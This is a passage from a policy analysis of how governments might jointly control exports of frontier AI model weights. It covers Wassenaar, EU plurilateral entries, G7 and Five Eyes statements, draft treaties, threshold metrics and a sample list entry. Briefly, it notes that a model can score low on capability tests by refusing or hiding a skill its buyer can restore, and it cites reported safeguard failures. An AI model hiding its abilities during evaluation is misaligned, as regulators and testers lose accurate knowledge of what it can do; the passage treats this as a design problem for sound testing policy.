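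The legal basis is less settled than the list suggests. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the Commission presented the September 2026 changes as additional commitments that the member states had accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement." The National Law Review distinguishes these commitments from decisions of the regimes. Both descriptions can be true if the EU states make the promise as Wassenaar members and Wassenaar itself decides nothing. An exporter that lost business could still argue in court that a promise no regime adopted is not a commitment under a regime. Cyprus, the only EU country outside the Arrangement, must also apply the entries.

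#### Could it carry an entry on AI models?

The method can be used beyond chips. The Commission needs a commitment from the member states, and they can commit to controlling software or technology as easily as machines. The series already covers software for developing or producing the new chipmaking tools, technology for designing gas turbine compressors, and technical databases for equipment that counters roadside bombs. An entry on model weights would fit in the EU list's category for computers, which already has an entry for quantum computers.

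EU sanctions law bans the sale to Russia of anything on the dual-use list, apart from specified exceptions, so the new entries fell under that ban on the day they took effect. An entry on model weights would also fall under it immediately.

According to SIPRI, the EU and other states based their chip and quantum entries on items that governments had already proposed and discussed in Wassenaar. No government is known to have proposed an entry on AI models there, so drafters have a reason to submit one even if they expect Russia to refuse it. The Experts Group would test the wording, and if the proposal failed, the EU and other willing states could adopt the resulting text themselves.

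Second, Europe matters far more to the supply of chips than to the supply of models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a European control on chipmaking tools can limit what factories elsewhere produce. No European developer has a comparable position in frontier AI. An EU list entry would bind the few European companies with models above the threshold, while American companies, which no longer face a US entry, could sell to the same customers.

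A plurilateral control on models therefore needs the United States. The chip controls offer some encouragement, because the United States began them largely alone in October 2022 and other producer countries joined later, as Belfield (2024) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield attributes their cooperation to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to alliance politics with Washington. BIS has also started to recognize the matching controls of like-minded states, which gives those states a reason to align.

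How firmly such a control binds a member depends on whether that member is in the EU. An EU member state that refused to apply the EU list would break EU law, and the Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. A non-EU partner that adopted the same text would be making only a national decision, which it could reverse at any time, as the United States did with its AI Diffusion Rule.

### Political clubs

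Leaders and ministers can act much faster if they do not try to write law. Between June and November 2026, three groups of US partners discussed access to AI or its protection, and none created a duty to license anything.

#### The G7 and "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the Commerce Department's letter cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported that several delegates raised an exemption with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner. It would restore access for a limited number of "trusted partners", which one diplomat said could be countries or companies. European governments had a practical reason to ask, since banks feared that Mythos could help attackers find flaws in their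 systems, and no European bank had yet been able to use it for defense.

The leaders did not adopt the scheme. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, their joint statement promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nobody took on an obligation to grant access or control exports. Nine days later the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from its restrictions on Mythos 5. The department chose them itself, and no public G7 document seems to set out who qualifies.

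The idea is still useful to a drafter, because it would let allies keep the defensive benefits of a restricted model. Its weakness is that the United States would decide who gets in, while partners would not need any export controls of their own. A scheme that admits countries needs criteria for judging a government's laws and security, whereas one that admits companies could include a well-protected bank in a country that no government would certify.

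Some arrangement is still needed even though the Commerce Department has lifted its order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left the legal authority behind it in place, so the department can send another letter at any time.

#### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence closely. Their interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. They committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity, according to the official text, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

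The wording of the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), which the UK government files as a policy paper, is weaker than a promise of access. Ministers committed to collaborate with companies, not to approve license applications. They set no deadline that would define "timely," and none of them appears to run export licensing. A minister whose country withheld a model from the other four would face embarrassment at the next meeting but no legal consequence.

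According to another sentence, which may matter more in the long run, the ministers "discussed" which characteristics of an AI model might require additional government scrutiny and compared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies. Five governments that can share classified test results have therefore begun to discuss what a control should cover. They did not publish any of the characteristics.

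#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other signers were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

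Tulsa Today reproduces the full text, which calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's official term. The signers defined sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, inputs and means of production that are "essential to SI supply chains". Such an item counts only if a hostile actor that acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers, or if its unauthorized transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signers' economic or national security.

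Model weights could easily fit this definition as software or knowledge, although the signers did not name them. They had mentioned models a year earlier, when the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) listed "frontier foundation models" among the parts of the supply chain on which members should form partnerships. Economic leverage is also a much broader ground for control than the grounds the existing regimes use. A government could invoke it to protect a company's market share, and other states may not want to help with that.

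The signers resolved to set up working groups and proposed five topics: policy frameworks that favor innovation, adoption of AI in important sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbors and supply chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience. None of these is explicitly about export controls, though the last could include them. The declaration contains no control list, licensing rule or penalty. VOA (2026) reported that the signers would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but the declaration's wording is looser. In it, the signers affirmed that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor" and repeated that cooperation on enforcing their own policies is important.

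The group includes Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside Wassenaar. It could therefore bring in technology and trading hubs that would otherwise apply a Wassenaar control only if they chose to copy it. Five of the nine partners (those four and India) were not among the 18 countries that the AI Diffusion Rule favored in January 2025. The EU and Taiwan did not sign. A list of trusted countries can change a great deal in two years, so drafters have reason to write down criteria for membership as well as names.

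### Binding treaties

Supporters of a treaty object that under the other options, no outside body checks whether a state keeps its commitments. Two proposals show what a treaty with export clauses and inspections might look like. Both control chips much more tightly than models, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

#### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. The ban would start at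 a hundredth of the threshold that BIS and the Chinese ministries chose for their export controls.

The draft treaty's export rules depend on membership. No member could sell or transfer AI chips or chipmaking equipment without authorization from a new technical body. That body would presume approval for chip sales between members and denial for all other chip sales. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need unanimous approval from the Executive Council, because a country could otherwise join, build factories with imported machines and then leave. The draft restricts the spread of models mainly through its research rules, which would forbid members to publish, teach or otherwise share banned training methods. The proposal also mentions barring non-members from using AI models through APIs, but the treaty text doesn't include this.

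To allow verification, each member would first have 120 days to place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues chose this limit so that small-scale cheating would take too long to be worthwhile. By their estimate, 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Members could also request inspections of suspicious sites, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours.

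To address the slowness of existing regimes, the draft would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Although these two countries disagree most often, this would reduce the number of possible objectors from 42 to two.

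The vetoes also weaken enforcement. The council could order a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In that case, Scher and colleagues rely on each country's own intelligence services and on a clause that permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These could be as extreme as sabotage and military strikes on data centers, and the council would review them only afterwards. Many governments would probably see that clause as a reason not to join.

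Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages. They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power in even fewer hands. The main objection for export control is that the treaty is meant to stop development, whereas most governments that want controls on AI models want their own companies to keep building them.

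#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes a more modest proposal modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety and security standards. A state that came into compliance could start buying again.

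The threat of losing access to chips would be effective because chips age quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them to stay competitive for long. The agreement would also need few members at first. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, nearly all of them in the United States or allied territories.

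Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival supply chains, would divide the world into approved and unapproved states, and might antagonize China further. In each case, Belfield replies that the existing American chip controls already have these effects, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in.

The agreement would not by itself stop a company from sending its weights abroad. But a drafter could borrow the condition and allow exports of weights only to countries whose data centers pass an international security inspection. The AI Diffusion Rule set security conditions company by company, so this would move the same judgment to an international body. Building that body would take time, since the International Atomic Energy Agency did not have a standard inspection agreement until thirteen years after its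 founding.

A treaty also needs a negotiating forum, and some of the obvious ones have the same consensus rule as Wassenaar. On 16 November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that Russia objected to the presence of observers, which blocked the agenda and halted the talks before noon. A month earlier, 163 states had voted for such negotiations in the General Assembly, and five, including Russia and the United States, had voted against. A large majority can show what most states want without getting the states that have the technology to sign.

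### The four options compared

| Option | Speed | Reach | Who can block it | If a member does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wassenaar entry** | Up to three years, then national lawmaking | 42 members, and non-members that copy the list | Any member, including Russia | Criticism from other members; no sanction |
| **EU 500 series and matching national controls** | About seven months in the EU's second round | 27 EU states, plus partners that adopt the same text | EU states by withholding a commitment; the Council or Parliament by objecting | EU court action against a member state; none against outside partners |
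| **Political club** | Days to months | Five to ten states so far | Any participant, by not signing | Embarrassment, or loss of access that another member controls |
| **Binding treaty** | Probably years | Whoever ratifies, with pressure on others through chip supply | In the superintelligence draft, the United States or China | Inspections, sanctions and, in that draft, possible use of force |

The fastest options are the least binding, so governments may want to use more than one. They could agree on principles in a club, submit a technical proposal to Wassenaar, and adopt it as a plurilateral control if Russia blocks it. The EU and its partners have taken the last two steps for chips and quantum computers.

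### China as a target or a member

China is in neither Wassenaar nor the Australia Group, and it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The State Department has said Pax Silica is not aimed at any one country. Drafters will have to decide more openly whether to restrict exports to China or seek its signature, because the two texts would look very different.

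A text aimed at China can be broad. Its members could restrict weights, training methods and chips together, refuse most applications for Chinese buyers, and share intelligence about what Chinese laboratories can do. They would need far less inspection of each other than under the superintelligence draft, since allies mostly rely on one another's courts and customs services. But China makes powerful models too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Denying American weights to a Chinese company might slow it, but a third country that members refused to supply could still buy a Chinese model, since China would have made no commitment to refuse that buyer.

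Making China a member would close that gap and narrow what the agreement could cover. Washington and Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to deny each other technology that both consider vital, but they might agree to keep certain tools away from terrorists and criminal hackers. Their national texts already overlap on cyber attacks. China's October draft would prohibit exports of AI for assisting them, and the American letter in June followed reports that Fable 5's safeguards against such use had failed.

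If China joined, the agreement would need stricter verification, because China and the United States would not take each other's word. Copying weights leaves far less trace than shipping chips, so inspectors would need access to data centers, and both sides would suspect them of spying. The text would also need careful drafting, because a rival could learn what to build from a precise description of a dangerous capability. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts inspections through a separate arrangement and declares itself bound by the treaty's principles.

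Belfield expects an international AI agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Governments could still cooperate with China on a second track, as in the AI summits that began in 2023, which had a wide forum that included China and a narrower one for American allies. They could keep a detailed control list among partners and seek a short, separate understanding with China on withholding the most dangerous tools from non-state groups.

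Even that would start from very little. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but VOA reported that it was still not operating by mid-November. Bessent said in November that the two governments would use talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

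## Defining which models are controlled

Governments need a list entry that lets a company determine whether its model requires a license, whichever forum they negotiate in. The drafters have to say what kind of item a model is, because that determines which standard exemptions apply. They also have to choose a property that separates controlled models from the rest and that both exporters and authorities can measure.

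### Software, technology or a new kind of item

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A file of weights is a list of numbers that a separate program, often a public one, combines with the user's input. The weights and program together are clearly software, but the weights alone fit the definition badly because they contain no instructions.

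Model weights fit "technology" somewhat better than "software," since they are information that a product needs to work, though the "models" in the definition of technology are probably engineering models. Engineers can read a blueprint and apply it, but nobody can read a frontier model's weights that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was inconsistent about this in January 2025. Its explanation of the AI Diffusion Rule called AI models "software programs," while the control entry, 4E091, classified their weights as technology.

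In the Australian Government's (2021) control list, source code can fall under the software controls alone or under both the software and technology controls.

A new class would describe weights more accurately, and US law has a partial precedent in encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses encryption software as if it were equipment because the concern is what the software does, not any information it contains. The concern with weights is also what they do. But a new class would require every member to revise the definitions that its licensing rules and penalties depend on, which would probably take much longer than adding an entry.

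Whether model weights are classed as software or technology matters because each class has its own general exemptions. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not control software that anyone can buy from stock without restriction, including online, and install without much help from the supplier. If weights were software, a developer could escape the control by selling copies to any buyer.

Technology has no retail exemption, but controls do not apply to the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an uncontrolled item. A developer could argue that the weights are exactly what a customer needs to operate an uncontrolled chat program. Wassenaar members have already disabled this exemption for four technology entries and could do the same for weights, which would make technology the better class.

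### Why general-purpose models escape the existing tests

An engineer might use a frontier model to improve a sonar until it exceeds a listed performance level. Only the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching that level is "required" for the sonar.

Technology can meet this test even if it has many uses. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition, different products may share the same required technology, which stays controlled even when it also applies to uncontrolled items. The responsible portion of a model is hard to find, however, because nobody can separate the part of the weights that did the sonar work. The engineer might also have reached the same result with another model or a good textbook. An authority would have to treat the whole model as sonar technology or leave all of it uncontrolled, and the second option fits the definition better.

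To be controlled, software has to be "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. The Wassenaar lists put defined terms in quotation marks and give all other words their dictionary meaning. "Specially designed" has no quotation marks in the lists, so each national authority decides how specific the developer's purpose must have been. SIPRI reports that some states apply the phrase more strictly than others. Even a strict reading would hardly cover a general-purpose model.

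The word "modified" covers a little more. If a defense contractor fine-tunes a general model on submarine recordings, the new version may fall under the control while the original stays outside it. A foreign navy could therefore import the original without a license and fine-tune it at home.

SIPRI recommends that states publish guidance on how they apply both tests to models. This would help companies that make specialized military models, but a general-purpose model would still not be peculiarly responsible for one product. An entry for general-purpose models has to name the weights directly, as 4E091 did. The neighboring American entry, 4E001, covers technology "according to the General Technology Note," which brings in the "required" test. 4E091 omitted that phrase, so an exporter only had to count operations.

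### Training compute

Most existing thresholds use training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether it will need a license. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends compute thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable and argues that they cannot govern what happens after training.

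Experts disagree on the right threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The limits apply to training, not exports, but the range suggests that the evidence for any particular danger threshold is weak.

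Outsiders also find it hard to check the figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' reports, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute themselves. An inspector could estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, but not precisely enough to settle a case close to the limit.

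A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that 10^26 operations was about double what the most advanced models had used by then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training run would have reached the threshold by mid-2025 and would be eight times the threshold by January 2027. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less compute. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering models that are no longer at the frontier while missing efficient ones that are just as capable.

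#### Distillation

A developer can stay under a compute limit by training a small model on a large model's answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* explains that the small model can keep much of the larger one's performance, so its own training compute is a poor measure of what it can do.

When a small model is trained on a large model's answers, the American entry adds the large model's operations to the small model's total. This works when one company owns both models. A company that collected a rival's answers through an API cannot do the addition because it does not know how much compute the rival used. The entry needs a default for this case, and the safest is to treat the small model as over the limit until the exporter shows otherwise.

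#### Compute spent on using the model

A trained model can also give better answers by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. The computation used to run a trained model is called inference compute. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when the model can sample repeatedly and reason for longer. None of the regimes the paper examined attaches an obligation to inference.

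Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute, with three extra orders of magnitude of inference counting as roughly two of training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with a thousand times the economical amount of inference would then count as a 10^26 model. The paper notes that running a model this way is expensive because every answer costs more. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute.

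*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) proposes a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. This suits export control best because the exporter knows how it trained the model but cannot calculate the inference compute in advance, since the buyer decides how many chips to run the model on after receiving the weights. However, developers now train most leading models to reason at length, so a threshold as low as 10^24 could cover a great many of them.

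### Parameter count, with a worked example

Parameter count is the easiest measure to verify, because anyone who holds the weights can count them without the developer's training records. But a large model isn't necessarily capable, and the developer chooses the size.

The two measures can give opposite answers for the same pair of models because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Training compute depends on the active part:

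operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two hypothetical models are each trained on 30 trillion tokens. Model A has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 100 billion are active for any token, so its training takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Model B has 600 billion parameters, all of them active, and its training takes 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

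| | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations | Two-trillion-parameter test | 10^26-operation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 2.4 trillion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| **Model B** | 600 billion | 600 billion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Not controlled | Controlled |

Small changes would exempt both models from control. If the developer of Model B stopped training after 27 trillion tokens, total compute would be 9.7 × 10^25. If the developer of Model A cut inactive parameters to bring the total down to 1.9 trillion, the compute would stay the same and the model would fall below both limits.

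The formula also shows the effect of the American rule on distillation. Suppose Model B writes 10 trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train Model C, which has 100 billion parameters. Model C's own training takes only 6 × 10^24 operations. Writing the data takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^25, and Model B's training adds 1.08 × 10^26. The total is 1.26 × 10^26, so Model C would need a license.

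The choice of measure also determines whose companies the controls affect most. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories, which are short of computing power, often use mixture of experts, and a compute test understates their models' capabilities. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 operations by October 2026, so American negotiators have a reason to want both tests, as in China's own draft.

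### Measured capability

A capability test measures the abilities that worry governments. For cyber attack, testers could give the model programs with flaws that are not publicly known and count how many flaws it finds and exploits without human help. For biology, they could check whether its advice would let a beginner solve the practical problems of growing a dangerous pathogen. Such tests also catch small specialized models. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. Training such a model might take far fewer than 10^26 operations.

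Governments already have some testing capacity. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that CAISI, the AI testing center at the US standards agency NIST, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Testers can evaluate any open-weight model without the developer's help, but for a closed model they need the developer's cooperation or at least API access.

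A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model will then do badly on a capability test even though it has the skill. A buyer who holds the weights can remove the refusals, so testers have to remove them first and fine-tune the model a little, as a determined buyer would. They also have to set how much inference compute the model may use, because a score obtained in ten minutes may be a poor guide to what the model can do in a week.

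If governments publish the test questions, developers can train around them and attackers can learn from them. But a company cannot classify its own model, as companies do under most export controls, if the questions are secret. Governments could publish a description of the dangerous ability, keep the questions in official laboratories, and tell each developer its model's result.

Capability thresholds go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds, because a working attack on a power grid is no less dangerous when chips get cheaper. Laboratories still need new test material every few months, because software makers fix the flaws that tests use and test questions leak into training data.

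### Rank, and the distance from the best open-weight model

A rank test, such as the global top ten in China's draft, does not need its threshold updated as models improve, but it depends on a reliable ranking. ChinaTalk notes that ranking bodies frequently disagree because they use different tests and rating methods, and a developer can avoid some rankings by not submitting its model. The test would also control ten models regardless of how many were dangerous, so it could cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. A model's status can change because a competitor released something better, so a company negotiating a long contract would not know whether it will need a license at delivery.

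A moving limit like the one in 4E091 measures how far a closed model is ahead of the best open-weight model. A company or government outside the agreement could loosen the control by publishing the weights of a strong model, though the control would have lost most of its purpose by then.

The American version expressed the lead as an amount of training compute, and recent Chinese models reveal a flaw in that approach. The largest Chinese training runs used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. If that is enough to match the best open-weight model, the exclusion would have freed only closed models that were already far below the 10^26 limit. The limit would not have risen, even though CAISI's results put leading open-weight models only six to eight months behind.

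Comparing test scores avoids this. The entry would exempt any closed model that scores no higher on the dangerous tasks than the best open-weight model, regardless of how much compute was used to train either. On CAISI's figures, the control would then delay the spread of a typical frontier model by well under a year. A government that wants longer protection would have to persuade developers everywhere to stop publishing the weights of strong models, which it cannot do through a list entry.

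| Measure | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer can slip under it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Arithmetic used in training | The developer; roughly, an inspector with chip records | Stop just short, distill a larger model, or rely on inference | Fast, as frontier compute doubles about every six months |
| **Parameter count** | Size of the model | Anyone who holds the weights | Choose a smaller total size | Fast, as new models grow |
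| **Measured capability** | Ability to do a specified dangerous task | A testing laboratory with access to the model | Hide the skill during tests, or remove it in a way the buyer can undo | Slowly, but the tests need replacing |
| **Rank** | Position among current models | Anyone, once states agree on a ranking | Stay out of the rankings | The number does not date, but a model's status can change at any time |
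| **Distance from the best open-weight model** | Lead over what is free to download | A laboratory that can test both models | Publish a strong model | Adjusts itself |

### How limits on computer speed aged

Governments have tried before to control a fast-moving digital technology with one number. For years the United States limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 it raised its limits and sorted countries into four tiers, according to the congressional audit office GAO (1998). The third tier included countries that might pose security or proliferation risks. A 1997 statute reproduced in the U.S. Code required prior approval for exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS, or above another level if the government set one.

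The government raised the limit repeatedly. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, raised the upper limit for the third tier from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS (*Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*, 1999). The limit rose to 28,000 in October 2000, to 85,000 in early 2001 and to 190,000 in January 2002, about 15 times the August 1999 figure. Officials mainly followed what was commercially available. The Federal Register notice *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justified 28,000 MTOPS on the grounds that computers at that speed were widely sold, which made it a "realistic and enforceable control level."

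Raising the MTOPS threshold did not fix the problems with the metric. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, while a buyer could link many weaker, uncontrolled computers into a faster cluster. Running a small AI model many times on one problem creates a similar gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, computer makers also complained that MTOPS no longer reflected how new machines worked. In December 2005, Wassenaar members adopted a new formula, adjusted peak performance, which counts trillions of weighted operations per second. The United States put it into law the following April in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

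The limit under the new measure also had to be raised, and Wassenaar members agreed to a higher one in December 2009. The American rule that implemented the change, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, shows that the President's required report reached Congress only in February 2011. Controls on AI chips now use both total processing performance and performance per unit of area. In the January 2025 rules, BIS controlled chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and chips with as little as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough.

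#### What a review clause needs

The computer limits suggest that a review clause needs more than a date for the next meeting, partly because countries can be slow to adopt an agreed change. Wassenaar members agreed on 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the United States changed its own list a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will quadruple during a year's delay. A threshold that rises automatically on a published schedule would avoid most of that delay.

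The reviewers should also have to reconsider the unit of measurement, since the 2005 change came five years after GAO had explained what was wrong with limits on single machines. They need evidence about danger as well as the market. The official report behind the 190,000 limit concentrated on which computers were available, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized it and called for more thorough analysis. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that a new justification still did not fully meet the legal requirements.

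Drafters also have to decide what happens if the members cannot agree. Without a special rule, the old number stays in force because changing it requires consensus. If the entry has an expiry date, one member can end the control by refusing to renew it. Expiry suits a small group of allies better than Wassenaar, where Russia has a vote.

### A sample entry

The entry below combines a broad screen, which a developer can apply during training, with a capability test that decides whether a model is controlled. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

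> **4.E.X.** 'Weights' of an AI model, other than weights "in the public domain", if either of the following applies:
>
> a. The model reaches a 'screening level' and the national authority has not confirmed that it is below every 'reference score'; or
>
> b. The national authority has notified the exporter that the model reaches a 'reference score'.
>
> **Note 1.** 4.E.X. does not apply to a model that scores no higher on any test in Technical Note 4 than a model whose weights have been "in the public domain" for at least 30 days.
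>
> **Note 2.** The exemption for minimum necessary technology in the General Technology Note does not apply to 4.E.X.
>
> **Technical notes**
>
> 1. 'Weights' are the values a model learns in training, in any format, whether the exporter sends them whole or in parts.
> 2. A 'screening level' is any of: 10^26 'training operations'; two trillion parameters; or 10^25 'training operations' if the developer trained the model to improve its answers by computing for longer.
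> 3. 'Training operations' include those used in all training after the first run. If another model's unpublished output accounts for more than 10 percent of them, they also include the operations used to train that model and to generate the data. An exporter that cannot establish this figure must treat the model as reaching a screening level.
> 4. A 'reference score' is a result that the members set for tests of a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, or to help make biological or chemical weapons. Before testing, testers remove the model's safeguards and may fine-tune it.
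>
> **Review.** The members review the tests every six months. The operation counts in Technical Note 2 double each year unless the members agree otherwise. Paragraph a. expires after three years unless they renew it.

- **"4.E.X."** puts weights under technology in the computer category, as the American entry did, and so avoids the retail exemption for software.
- **"'Weights' of an AI model"** names the item directly, so nobody has to ask whether a model is "required" or "specially designed" for something else. Any format and any part count, because an exporter could otherwise compress the file or split it.
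- **"In the public domain"** keeps the usual exemption for published information. It has double quotation marks because Wassenaar already defines the phrase.
- **"Unless the national authority has confirmed"** makes the developer of a large model seek a test before exporting, and frees it if the model turns out to be harmless. Without this clause, harmless models would need licenses as ordinary training runs grow.
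- **"Has notified the exporter"** reaches small specialized models. The company learns its status from the authority because it cannot see the test questions. This works like an is-informed letter, except that the members have agreed on the grounds in advance.
- **"Scores no higher"** ends the control once a free model is as good at the dangerous tasks. The 30 days give laboratories time to test a newly published model.
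- **Note 2** answers the argument that weights are merely what a customer needs to run an uncontrolled program.
- **The three screening levels** cover Model A through its size and Model B through its compute. The lower compute level applies to models that gain most from inference. It is ten times higher than the 10^24 suggested in 2025, to keep the number of tests manageable.
- **"Cannot establish this figure"** deals with a company that distilled a competitor's model through an API. Paragraph a. still lets the company clear its model by having it tested.
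- **"Remove the model's safeguards"** makes testers examine what a buyer could get from the weights, which may be much more than an ordinary user sees.
- **"Double each year"** raises the compute limits without a vote, but more slowly than frontier compute has grown, so the newest models stay inside the screen.
- **"Expires after three years"** applies only to the screen, which dates fastest. If one member blocked renewal, an authority could still notify exporters under paragraph b.

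## Defining what counts as an export

A list entry specifies which models are controlled, but exporters also need to know which acts require a license. At least six acts can give foreigners access to a frontier model: sending the weights abroad, storing them on a foreign server, offering hosted access, employing a foreign engineer, fine-tuning the model for a foreign customer, and supplying the computing power for someone else's training. US law is fairly clear on moving weights and employing foreign staff. Since June 2026, lawyers have disputed how it treats hosted access, and the US government wrote a new rule on computing power in November.

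### Sending and storing weights

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner." Uploading model weights to a customer in Brazil qualifies, and so does carrying them there on a hard drive. The AI Diffusion Rule also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so the Brazilian customer would have needed permission to pass the weights to another Brazilian company. A shared text needs the same coverage, or the first foreign buyer could pass the weights on to anyone.

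It is less obvious whether storing weights abroad counts as an export, because a company may put them on its own server without giving them to anybody. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers might need to do this to serve foreign customers well, but it still counted the move as an export because a copy abroad is easier to steal.

A separate section of the American regulations lists activities that are not exports. According to a commentary by TIMEWELL, these include storing encrypted data abroad, if the encryption meets a federal standard and the company does not intentionally store the data in a country in group D:5, which includes China and Russia. An encrypted backup of a model's weights could qualify. Weights on a server that answers customers' requests probably could not, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model.

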